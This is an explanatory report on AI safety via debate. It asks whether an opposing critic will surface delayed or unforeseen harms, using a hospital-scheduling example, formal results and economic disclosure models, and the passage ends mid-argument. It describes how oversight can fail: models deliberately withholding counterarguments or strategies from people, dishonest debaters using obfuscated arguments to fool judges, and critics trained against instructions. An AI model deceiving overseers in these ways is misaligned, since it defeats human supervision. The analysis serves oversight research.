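# Whether an Opposing AI Debater Will Find Harms That Neither Side Was Trained to Look For

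## How AI debate works and what it can leave unsaid

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, and training makes each debater better at winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute have since developed it. The method is based on the observation that a person who would never have found a flaw alone may recognise it easily once an opponent points it out.

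The method therefore depends heavily on the opponent. A judge who does not think of a harm independently learns of it only if a debater raises it, and the rules do not require debaters to raise every harm. Whether debate protects against a subtle harm, especially one that appears years after the decision, depends on how widely the debaters search before they speak and whether both can overlook the same harm.

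### The game and its two forms

The version that Irving and colleagues describe has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

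The judge works from a plain instruction, such as to choose the debater "who said the most useful true thing".

The running example from Irving and colleagues is the question of where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer and seems to be winning until the first debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer to that, Bali wins. The exchange never mentions Bali's nicer beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers or the existence of Hawaii. These omissions are deliberate. All the possible arguments and replies form a tree far too large to show to anyone, and a debate follows one path through it. A debater who abandons its line of argument halfway to suggest Hawaii loses.

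If the debaters are strong, one path can stand in for the whole tree, because a debater with a better argument elsewhere would have used it. An amateur who watches two professionals play a single game of Go learns something about who is better, even without understanding the moves. Similarly, a consideration that nobody mentions in a good debate should not have been able to change the result. That inference holds only if the debaters knew about the consideration and chose not to raise it. If neither debater had known that the traveller needed a passport, the vacation debate would have ended sooner and looked just as convincing.

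Many later experiments use a different layout, in which one debater, the proposer, offers an answer or a plan and the other, the critic, examines it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the critic earns a reward only for turning the judge against the proposer's solution. This competitive setup matters most here because the hope under examination concerns an opponent that gains from finding fault.

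The opponent's task differs between the two layouts. With rival answers, a debater can beat Alaska by naming Bali, without knowing what is wrong with Alaska. A critic offers no alternative, so it must find a fault. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify all of it, but they can quickly judge a few faulty lines that a critic shows them. This works best when the fault is in particular lines. A plan can also do harm through its accumulated effect over years, without any single line being at fault.

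### How debaters learn to win

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model doesn't need to be shown a good attempt, but it does have to happen to produce one, because training can strengthen only behaviour that occurs. Researchers call trying new behaviour exploration. In debate, the score comes from the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics problems and had a weaker AI model judge each debate eight times. The proposer received r, its share of the votes, and the critic received 1 − r, so a proposer who won six of the eight votes earned 0.75 and its critic earned 0.25.

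Self-play is training in which a model plays against itself or copies of itself. It produced some of the strongest programs for Go and chess. Part of its appeal is that the difficulty rises automatically, because as one side improves, the other must play better to beat it. Irving and colleagues also wanted debaters of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger one might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. Using one model for both sides achieves this. Kenton and colleagues had one model play both proposer and critic, with different prompts. They hid each side's private reasoning from the other and trained the model on both roles at once. But because both debaters draw on the same knowledge, it is reasonable to suspect that they tend to overlook the same things.

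Designers of debate hope that this training will bring the debaters to an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. Irving and colleagues base their case on one empirical claim, that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim is true, they hope that at every equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, "trying to uncover details or counterarguments the other agent missed". Any expectation that debate will reveal unnoticed harms depends on this hope. The hope concerns optimal play, as do the mathematical proofs about debate. When play is only close to optimal, Irving and colleagues hope for debaters who try to be honest but sometimes miss arguments.

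Irving and Askell (2019) keep the same distinction in a follow-up essay, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They warn that if debaters are bad at predicting which debates will win, they will fail to think of important arguments and the answers will get worse. They still hope that the results will not be malicious, provided the two sides are well matched. So the early proponents expected imperfect debaters to leave things out, and their limited confidence was that debate would guard against deceit.

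*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) addresses the gap with an explicit requirement. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where people plan to use it. This one requires an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that a trained model is not missing large rewards from strategies it never tried. The main concern is a model that deliberately avoids a strategy, for instance by never using a good counterargument in order to keep it hidden from people. A critic that failed to find a line of objection by accident would also fail the requirement. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how to obtain such guarantees, but they listed several ideas, including training a second model to predict how much more reward further exploration would bring.

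### What a critic learns to look for

Debate training rewards the critic when the judge sides against the proposer. It doesn't give the critic a list of harms to look for, such as cost, patient safety, staffing or effects in the distant future. An objection about a trivial slip earns the same reward as one about a disaster if both change the same number of votes.

Kenton and colleagues saw this reward outweigh a direct instruction. They wrote two prompts for their critic. One told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only flaws that mattered, while the other told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right. By the end, it behaved the same way under both prompts and rarely conceded. It pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which the judge found convincing, and it quibbled about ambiguous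 wording, which occasionally won some votes but seldom a majority. A request for breadth ("consider all long-term effects") would probably lose its effect as the request for restraint did, unless breadth also won votes.

Word limits can also lead a critic to leave objections out. Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words because, in preliminary runs without a cap, the critic wrote at length and won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. A critic with 100 words does best to use them on its most promising objection, since adding a second, however serious, leaves fewer words for the first.

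Suppose a hospital wants shorter waiting times, and an AI proposer offers a new operating schedule that gives the hard operations to senior surgeons, who finish them faster, and the routine ones to junior surgeons. Waiting times fall as promised. Ten years later the senior surgeons are retiring, and the hospital has no one trained to replace them because the junior surgeons never performed the hard operations.

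This is a delayed harm, one that appears only after the judge has decided and the debaters have received their rewards. The training algorithm uses the judge's vote at the end of the debate, and events in the operating theatre a decade later can't change that vote. The shortage can therefore affect training only through the judge's opinion of a forecast. A critic that predicts a shortage wins if the judge finds the prediction plausible, whether it is correct or invented. In mathematics, experimenters can check whether the judge is being fooled by comparing the verdicts with known answers, but for the hospital there is no known answer until the harm has occurred.

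The critic can also raise flaws that are easier to prove. The schedule may double-book a theatre on Thursdays or exceed the overtime budget, and the judge can check either complaint immediately. A critic that had found both the double booking and the missing successors might well raise the double booking first.

Much also depends on the question the debaters are given. If it is "Will this schedule cut waiting times?", the true answer is yes, and an honest critic has no reason to mention training. Buhl and colleagues describe a similar problem in their own scheme, where debaters examine research papers written by an AI system. They note that asking whether a paper contains untrue claims may not catch statements that are true but misleading, and they suggest that "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful errors" may need other methods. The hospital schedule fits that description closely,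 because no single decision to give a hard operation to a senior surgeon is a mistake.

The incentive still has value. A critic that thinks of the shortage can win by raising it, at least if the question is broad enough to include it, and a critic that is losing on the obvious points has a reason to look further. Irving and colleagues observe that a debater who is behind may search for subtle arguments that have some chance of proving important, but that being behind can also make lying attractive.

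### Withheld, findable and unforeseeable harms

If neither debater in the hospital debate mentions how junior surgeons will learn, the debate has a shared omission, which is a relevant consideration that both debaters leave out. What debate could have done about it depends on what the debaters knew.

A debater may have known of the harm and withheld it. The proposer has an obvious motive to do so, and the critic may have preferred to argue its point about overtime. Debate's designers had this kind of harm most clearly in mind. Shah and colleagues present debate as a way to bring out the knowledge an AI system used to produce its answer. If the answer is not the best the system knows how to give, its opponent can point that out and win. Self-play helps because a critic running on the same model as the proposer has access to whatever the proposer knows.

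However, their broad notion of knowledge includes information that researchers could read from a model's internal activity even though the model cannot put it into words. In this sense, a model might "know" that such schedules tend to precede staffing trouble while neither debater can say so. Shah and colleagues recognise this difficulty and want oversight to account for reasons that an AI system cannot make explicit, but a debate can include only what the debaters state.

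A findable harm is one that no debater has thought of but that more searching with available knowledge would reveal. For example, surgeons learn hard operations by performing them, and they eventually retire. Any capable language model has both facts available, but nobody in the debate has connected them. Asking who will be operating in ten years would lead a debater to the connection in a step or two.

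A change to the example makes the harm unforeseeable. Suppose the schedule leaves junior surgeons enough hard cases to meet every known training standard. Six years later, a new technique replaces the old ones, and it requires a skill that surgeons had unknowingly learned from the operations the schedule took away. No search at the time of the debate would have revealed this. A critic could still argue that the long-run effects are uncertain, and Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is warranted. But that warning applies to almost any schedule, and they concede that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nothing is certain.

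Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment, where an AI system causes harm knowingly, from mistakes, where it causes harm without realising it. Debate is part of their plan for misalignment. They say that even full access to everything a system knows would not prevent accidental side effects it did not know about, such as those of a newly designed compound with unexpectedly destructive properties. For mistakes, they look to other measures, such as more capable systems, automatic checks on actions before they take effect, and deployment in stages. Findable and unforeseeable harms are both mistakes in this sense. A shortage that builds up over ten years might count as what they call a structural risk, a harm nobody intends whose cause extends over so long a period that people have time to counteract it.

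The 2018 proposal goes further than this, because debaters who try to uncover what the other side missed would look for findable harms as well as withheld ones. Whether real debaters do so has to be tested. It is fair to expect it of them because the necessary knowledge is available, but no reviewer could find harms that are unforeseeable.

The judge cannot easily tell which of these situations has arisen. In another game that Irving and colleagues devised, two people argue about a photograph that the judge cannot see, and each may reveal one pixel of it. If a debater makes a claim about a pixel and the opponent declines to reveal it, the judge can take this as an admission that the claim is true, because both debaters can see the whole photograph. The judge can't draw the same conclusion from silence in a debate about a hospital over ten years, because neither debater can see everything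 that will happen there. A critic might not mention the training problem because it judged the problem weak or because it never thought of it, and the transcript would be the same in both cases. The judge could ask about training, but only after identifying that harm without the debaters' help.

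## What the proofs about optimal debate assume

If both debaters played perfectly, the judge could infer from their silence about junior surgeons that the objection about a coming shortage fails. A perfect critic would have raised it if it could have won the debate. Several mathematical results make this reasoning exact, but they assume the debaters have knowledge or computing power that real debaters lack.

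### Perfect play as a search over every objection

To state their main theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast procedure, H, that never makes mistakes. H reads the question and the debaters' statements and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. Suppose the question q is whether the hospital can cut waiting times without serious harm. The proposer offers a schedule x, the critic answers with an objection y, and H gives its verdict. Under perfect play the verdict is yes exactly when

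*there is an x such that, for all y, H(q, x, y) = 1.*

The proposer needs a schedule that survives every objection the critic could make. The words "for all y" cover every statement within the length limit, whether or not anyone has thought of it. One such statement is that the schedule will leave the hospital short of trained surgeons in ten years. If H would accept that objection, a perfect critic will find it and use it to defeat the schedule, so a perfect proposer would offer a different one. The ten-year delay makes no difference, because the critic can state the objection today. The debate would miss only unforeseeable harms, because no statement available today would give the judge good grounds for rejecting a schedule over them.

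Longer debates add further rounds of "there is" and "for all". To measure what these debates can achieve, Irving and colleagues use complexity classes, which group problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge working alone in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, can solve the problems in the class P. A judge who checks the answer of a single, unopposed AI system can solve those in NP. With debate, the judge can solve those in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. They prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who will reach the right answer after a debate of polynomial length if both debaters play optimally. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

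Counting prime numbers shows how a short debate can settle such a large question. Suppose the proposer states how many primes there are below 2³⁰ (roughly a billion) and how many lie in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the critic names that half. The proposer then splits that half in the same way. After thirty splits, the debaters disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check that number and do some addition. The judge can judge the whole tree by one line of argument here because the critic knew at every split which half contained the error.

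The number of possible objections doesn't matter either. Irving and colleagues compare debate with amplification, in which a person breaks a question into smaller ones, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. To find the best of many holiday destinations, amplification needs more rounds as the list grows. A debate needs only two statements, one naming a destination and one naming a better destination, however long the list is. A critic can therefore pick one objection out of millions without lengthening the debate. Debate can also work when no human could have thought of the right question to ask. But the critic has to find the objection, and the theorem gives it unlimited computing power to do so.

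Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect practical systems to achieve all of PSPACE. They list the unlimited debaters and the error-free judge among the simplifications that better theory should remove. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that Voudouris and colleagues have shown that systematic errors by the judge can let a dishonest debater win, although a diverse jury may reduce the risk.

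Ten-year forecasts raise another difficulty, because chance affects who resigns, retires late or applies for a job. Debaters can narrow their disagreement to one step if a simulation follows fixed rules, as they do with primes, but if each step includes random events, a dishonest debater can choose events that suit its case. It might describe a future in which a skilled outsider applies in year three, a senior surgeon postpones retirement in year five and another applicant arrives in year seven. A judge who checked any one of those years would find it plausible, yet the whole sequence is very unlikely. Irving and colleagues suggested some countermeasures, such as showing the judge another equally plausible future, but did not solve the general problem.

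### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, also assume perfect debaters, but they limit how much the debaters can tell the judge. Their simplest model, feature debate, describes a world as an endless list of features, each of them a number between 0 and 1. The question asks for the value of some function f of those features, which also lies between 0 and 1. It might be the probability that the schedule will cause a shortage of surgeons. The debate runs as follows:

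1. Both debaters see every feature of the world. Each gives an answer, a₁ or a₂.
2. They take turns revealing features until each has revealed N of them. A coin toss decides who starts. They do not lie, because the judge could check a disputed feature and penalise the liar.
3. The judge forms a final belief, m. It is the average of f over all the worlds that match the revealed features, weighted by how likely the judge considered each world at the start.
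4. The first debater scores |m − a₂| − |m − a₁| and the second scores the negative of that, so each wants its own answer to be closer to m.

The error is the distance between the winning answer and the true value of f. The judge reasons correctly about each feature but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal.

The model was inspired by an experiment with handwritten digits that Irving and colleagues ran in 2018. Two search programs took turns revealing pixels of an image to a classifier, which acted as judge. The programs could consult the judge while planning their moves, so their play was close to optimal. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Both programs had the full image, so neither could overlook a pixel.

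Kovařík and Carey prove that feature debate leads to the truth whenever f depends on at most N features, because either debater can then reveal everything relevant without the other's help. If f depends on N + 1 features, however, the error in the worst case is 1, the largest possible.

For example, suppose that a shortage will follow only if four facts all hold: senior surgeons perform all the hard operations, juniors cannot learn them in any other way, the seniors will retire within ten years, and the hospital cannot hire replacements. Each debater may reveal only three facts, so the critic can establish three of the four, and the proposer, who knows all four, spends its turns on other subjects. If the judge began by thinking each fact almost impossible, it will continue to think a shortage very unlikely until the fourth fact is revealed, even though a shortage is certain. This problem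 may be especially likely with delayed harms, because an argument from today's schedule to a consequence ten years away usually needs several steps.

The average error can also be high. Kovařík and Carey consider a question whose answer depends on whether an odd or even number of N + 1 yes-or-no features hold. Until the judge has seen all of them, the unseen features are equally likely to leave the answer unchanged or reverse it. The judge's belief therefore stays at one half, the debaters' best answer is one half, and the error is always one half.

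They also propose a way to detect a failing debate. The last speaker often has an advantage, since nobody can reply to its final point. Designers can run the debate with each side speaking last and compare the judge's final beliefs. If the two beliefs differ by δ, the debate's worst-case error is at least δ/2, so a large gap is a warning sign. But a small gap is not evidence that the debate has reached the truth. In the shortage example, the judge ends near 0 whoever speaks last, so the gap is almost zero while the error is almost 1.

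The calculations become simpler if the features are independent pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question. Log-odds are a convenient way to express the judge's belief. They are the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no, so a belief of 50% has log-odds of 0 and higher beliefs have positive log-odds. Each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount:

*final log-odds = starting log-odds + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ*

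Here eᵢ is the logarithm of how much more likely that evidence would be if the answer were yes than if it were no. Each debater does best to reveal its strongest evidence, and the order of speaking has no effect. The verdict's error, measured in log-odds, is the difference between the evidence the two sides did not have time to reveal. If each debater presents its evidence from strongest to weakest, nothing it leaves out can be stronger than the last thing it said. A judge who knows the number of relevant features can use this to bound the verdict's error.

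### When neither debater can name the feature

These results all assume that both debaters see the whole world. Kovařík and Carey mention debaters with imperfect information as a natural extension but do not analyse that case. The analysis below is this report's own extension of their model.

Let K be the set of features that the debaters can name, and suppose that it is the same for both. A debater with nothing left to reveal may pass. Suppose also that K is small enough for either debater to reveal all of it in N turns. Then either side can bring the judge to the belief

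*m = E[f | K],*

which is the average of f over all the worlds that match the known features. Neither side can hold the judge at any other belief. If the critic would gain by keeping one of the known features back, the proposer would lose by the same amount and would reveal it. Both debaters therefore do best to answer E[f | K].

More rounds do not help, because the judge has already heard everything the debaters can say. The order of speaking makes no difference, so the warning sign reads zero. The error is the distance between the true value of f and E[f | K], and it depends entirely on features that nobody mentioned. The debate looks just like one that has reached the truth, because the debaters agree and the judge's belief has settled.

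In the hospital case, suppose the question is whether the schedule is good, and the judge starts with log-odds of 0. The debaters know that waiting times will fall, which adds 2.0, and that overtime costs will rise, which subtracts 0.5. Neither debater thinks of the missing successors, which would subtract 3.0.

| Evidence included | Log-odds | Probability that the schedule is good |
|---|---|---|
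| None | 0 | 50% |
| Shorter waiting times | +2.0 | 88% |
| Shorter waiting times and overtime | +1.5 | 82% |
| All of the above and missing successors | −1.5 | 18% |

The judge approves the schedule with 82% confidence, but the omitted fact would have reduced that to 18%. The limit on the judge's error that holds for fully informed debaters also fails here. The critic's last and weakest point was worth 0.5, so the judge would conclude that anything left unsaid was worth no more than that, but the omitted fact was worth six times as much.

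If the judge's starting beliefs are accurate, 82% is a reasonable figure, because about 82 of every 100 schedules with this known evidence will turn out well. This schedule is one of the others, but the judge has no way to tell which those are. A judge who also reasoned that a good critic would have mentioned any serious problem would take the critic's silence as reassurance and become more than 82% confident, which would make matters worse.

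The numbers would be the same if the proposer knew about the missing successors and the critic did not, because the proposer would lose by mentioning them. A harm will be mentioned in the debate only if the critic knows about it.

Not every omission does this much damage. Kovařík and Carey prove that a short debate comes close to the truth when later features matter less and less. Suppose the first feature can change the answer by at most L/2, the second by at most L/4, and so on, and each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. After 16 rounds, the error is at most L/16. Similarly, a shared omission does little damage if the features outside K have little influence. But a debater that has never thought of a feature cannot tell the judge how much influence it has.

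### Flaws that both debaters suspect and neither can find

Debaters with limited computing power may be unable to locate an error even when they know that something is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument containing a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem.

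Their simplest example again involves prime numbers. A computer can quickly establish that a very large number has factors, but researchers know of no fast way to find them. A dishonest debater who says that the number has none can claim that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false but has to guess which one, and splitting the ranges further only repeats the difficulty. The earlier debate about counting primes worked because the critic always knew which half to attack.

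Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would defeat debate, since the honest side could explain to the judge that finding factors is hard. The physics arguments worried them more. Honest arguments about the same questions were also long, and a mistake at any of many points could have ruined them. In two honest arguments that they mapped, less than half of each already came to about 30 steps, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side. In both the honest and the dishonest case, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says an error is unlikely, and another who says there is probably one somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. It must be either short enough to check or so robust that only a large number of errors could overturn it.

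The hospital proposer could produce such an argument without being dishonest. Suppose it defends the schedule with 400 claims that enough qualified surgeons will be available, one for each of 40 kinds of operation in each of the next ten years. The critic has noticed that junior surgeons are getting little practice, so it suspects that some of these claims are false, but it cannot work out which operation will run short of surgeons, or when. It can only say that each claim has a small chance of being wrong, and a critic could say the same about a sound schedule.

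This critic is still in a better position than one that has never considered training, because it has a doubt to express. The later theoretical work helps a critic with a doubt much more.

### What two later protocols repair

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes the assumption that an honest debater has unlimited computing power. In the basic version of the protocol, the proposer writes out its complete argument, the critic points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If a person with enough patience could verify the whole argument in T steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps of computation, and the judge makes a fixed number of human judgements however large T is. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

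The protocol also applies when the proposer invents a plan and then argues that it will work, as in the hospital debate. In another version, which handles chance, the two debaters generate each random event together. Each contributes a number without controlling the other's, so neither can choose outcomes that favour its case. This version requires that the final answer not be too sensitive to small errors in the probabilities, and the number of human judgements grows with the square of that sensitivity.

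The protocol prevents obfuscated arguments by making the proposer write out every step, so that any error is in a particular step and the critic can check them all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is also the protocol's main limitation, because it covers only arguments that a human could have checked in full. An AI system may reach a conclusion quickly by using patterns it learned from a huge amount of data. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later account of this work, explains that spelling out such a conclusion in steps that people can judge might take far too long even for the AI system. Debaters could save time by expanding only the disputed parts, but then the critic may not know which part to dispute, and obfuscated arguments become possible again.

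Shared omissions also remain because these theorems define the right answer as the verdict people would reach if they carried out a given checking procedure in full. In one example from the 2023 paper, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher's instructions are to search for studies, discard those with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that lasted at least six weeks, and analyse the results. The critic can challenge a decision to discard a particular study, and human raters will settle the dispute. But suppose the researcher forgot to ask for unpublished studies, which are more likely to have found no effect. The proposer can then follow every instruction correctly, and the critic will have no faulty step to point to.

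Likewise, if the hospital's checking procedure covers waiting times, budgets and bookings, the protocol can guarantee correct answers about those. Adding the instruction "confirm that nothing important is missing" would technically cover the missing successors, but the whole search would then be a single step that relies on human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the opponent altogether and studies protocols in which a single AI system proves its results to the judge. That may be a good way to check a specified computation, but it leaves nobody with a reason to bring up something that the specification left out.

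*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments that are too long to write out and changes the critic's task. The proposer, here called the prover, still breaks its claim into smaller ones. The critic, here called the estimator, gives a probability for each smaller claim instead of having to find the false one. The prover then chooses one claim and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. It gains only if it is right, and it gains more when the estimate is further off. The debate continues on the chosen claim, and human judgement settles the last round.

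Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably choose a true one, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover tries this again in the next round, the estimate is off by at most one point. The prover can gain very little this way. When neither side can locate the flaw, the estimator wins and the judge does not accept the original claim. This is an improvement for the critic with a doubt about 400 staffing claims, because it can now win with well-judged doubt.

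Some sound arguments will also fail. An honest prover can be sure of success only if it knows the answer to every smaller claim and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims have a limited effect on the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, which gives a ρ of 4. An argument that a schedule is safe because all 400 staffing claims are true is much more fragile, with a ρ of 400, because one false claim defeats it. The prover would have to find a more stable argument, perhaps by planning for spare surgeons in every specialty. A revision of the paper dated July 2026 corrected an error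 in its main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

The proof also shows only that a good enough estimator exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct it by repeatedly comparing its estimates with the true answers, and they point out that nobody could run this procedure because obtaining those answers would take exponential computation. Training would have to find the estimator another way, which requires exploration guarantees. Elasky and colleagues also note that the safety case by Buhl and colleagues needs assumptions about exploration, convergence and obfuscated arguments, in addition to a trustworthy reward.

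An estimator could in principle allow for harms that it cannot name. If ambitious hospital schedules often went wrong for unexpected reasons, it could give all of them lower probabilities. To learn this, it would need the outcomes of earlier schedules, but the protocol rewards it according to human judgements made at the end of each debate, years before the shortage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a useful test of whether training has worked. If the prover cannot find stable arguments whose parts it understands, its average payoff falls below a known threshold. But the payoff depends on the claims that the debaters examine, so a harm that appears in none of them does not affect it.

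### Whether the critic need only know what the proposer knows

Barnes and Christiano answer the complaint that debaters cannot know everything by saying that, like Shah and colleagues, they are concerned with harm from misalignment, not from incompetence. A misaligned model that recommends a dangerous plan knows what the plan will do and knows that people would object. A supervisor who knew everything the model knows would also foresee the danger and could train the model not to make such plans. On this view, the critic has to match the proposer's knowledge, as self-play is meant to ensure, but does not have to find every possible harm.

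The reply works well for withheld harms. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, the New York official who drafted laws with a few phrases that gave him great power without the legislators noticing. Moses understood what those phrases did, so an opponent with the same legal knowledge and a reason to expose him could have pointed them out.

Matching the proposer's knowledge is difficult. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an overseer who rewards an agent according to how good its actions appear. The agent has an incentive to choose actions that really are good if the reward is an efficient estimate of their value relative to the agent, roughly meaning that the agent cannot predict the estimate's errors. Even an overseer more intelligent than the agent can fail to meet this condition. For example, a student who copies an essay knows its source, but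 a far more learned examiner may not.

Christiano proposes a stricter standard in *Towards formalizing universality*. Roughly, a system for answering questions is universal if it is better informed than any simpler computation. Suppose an onlooker learns that a simpler computation expects a schedule to leave the hospital with two qualified surgeons, and that the universal system expects ten. The onlooker should expect about ten. This has to hold for every quantity, whatever else the onlooker learns about the two sets of beliefs. Someone who trusted the system this much would not expect a plan made by a simpler computation to trick it.

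A critic can know as much as the proposer and still miss a harm it could have found, if neither has connected the facts that would reveal it. Barnes and Christiano would call this incompetence, which their argument does not claim to prevent.

That limitation matters more because debate training can plausibly make harms that no model knows about more likely than they are under ordinary human planning. Suppose the proposer tries three kinds of schedule, which leave junior surgeons with 40%, 20% or none of the hard operations and cut waiting times by 5%, 10% and 15% respectively. All three stay within budget and avoid double bookings. If the debates cover only waiting times, budgets and bookings, the third kind will win most often, and training will make the proposer more likely to produce it. Training will then have selected the schedule that does the most damage to the next generation of surgeons,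 even though no model has represented that damage, because the damage accompanies the shorter waiting times that the judge rewards.

A good critic could even add to this pressure. Shortening waiting times usually makes something else worse. If the critic always catches excessive overtime and double bookings, the proposer will learn to avoid schedules with those problems. The schedules that still cut waiting times may then be the ones that cause harms the critic doesn't check for, even if neither model deceives anyone.

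The judge's 82% confidence would then be too high. The belief E[f | K] is right on average only if the judge's starting beliefs fit the schedules that training produces. A judge who learned from ordinary schedules, in which juniors always got some practice on hard cases, would be too trusting of schedules that had been selected for shorter waits over thousands of rounds. The size of this effect would depend on how strongly training selects and how closely the hidden harm follows the visible benefit, and the theorems do not settle either.

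*Towards formalizing universality* briefly discusses selection. Christiano observes that anyone who selects among many computations may find one that tricks the overseer, and he suggests applying the standard to the whole process, including the selection. The overseer would then have to know whatever the selection process could reveal. This would help somewhat in the hospital case. A record of training would show that winning schedules kept moving hard operations from junior to senior surgeons, and an overseer who knew this would have a good reason to ask why.

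However, the record would not contain the answer. No reward during training depended on who was available to operate ten years later, so the selection process could not carry any information about the shortage. Someone would still have to work out the consequences of the pattern. The theorems assume that this reasoning takes no effort or that its conclusions are already known, but a real critic will learn to do it only if it tends to win debates.

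## When looking for a hidden harm pays the debater

A critic that spends effort searching for a hidden harm could have spent it on an easier objection. Economists have studied similar choices since the 1980s, using mathematical models in which sellers, lobbyists or lawyers decide what evidence to gather and what to tell a decision maker. These models give good reasons to set one side against another. But most of them assume that the decision maker knows what kinds of facts could exist, and a judge who has never considered the hidden harm does not.

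### Why opponents help

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In the paper's setting, a party can withhold a fact but cannot invent one, because the decision maker can verify every fact a party presents.

Sometimes one party is enough to reveal the truth. Suppose a seller knows a product's quality on a scale from 1 to 10, and a buyer will order more units the better the product is. The seller can choose to prove that the quality is at least some number. A seller with a 10 will prove it. The buyer then knows that anyone who hasn't proved a 10 has a 9 at best, so a seller with a 9 gains by proving the 9, and the same reasoning continues down the scale. A sceptical buyer, who assumes the lowest quality that the proof allows, therefore learns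 the true quality. Economists call this unravelling.

The buyer has to know the scale and that the seller wants to sell as much as possible. Milgrom and Roberts find that a decision maker who knows this much may not need competition, and that competition is not generally enough for one who is naive or poorly informed about the relevant variables. Parties with sufficiently opposed interests are an exception, because competition between them can reduce how much the decision maker needs to know in advance. Debate fits this exception well, since a fact that would lose the proposer votes would gain the critic the same number. But the exception concerns facts the parties already have.

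Real audiences are also less sceptical than the theory requires. In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) report that in experiments with a single relevant dimension, senders often withhold bad news and receivers remain too optimistic about what they have not heard. In *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, Penczynski, Koch and Zhang found that competition between sellers increased disclosure, but buyers only partly accounted for selective reporting.

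Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why opponents may also gather more evidence than one neutral investigator. Suppose a health ministry may expand a hospital, shrink it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for expanding it, for shrinking it, or for both. If only one kind turns up, the ministry makes that change. If both turn up, they cancel out and the ministry leaves the hospital alone, as it would with no evidence. The ministry can base what it pays investigators only on its final decision. Suppose also that each search costs 1 and succeeds 40% of the time.

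A single investigator who earns a bonus when the ministry acts has little reason to search both sides, because a second discovery would cancel the first. One search leads to action 40% of the time, and two searches do so 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. The second search costs 1 and adds only eight percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 1/0.08 = 12.5 to cover it. The ministry then expects to pay at least 0.48 × 12.5 = 6 for work that costs 2. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus of this kind would make the investigator do both.

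Now suppose the ministry hires one advocate for each side. An advocate wins by finding evidence when the other does not, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. An advocate who doesn't search cannot win, so a prize of about 4.17 is enough to make searching worthwhile. The ministry expects to pay each advocate 1, the cost of the search.

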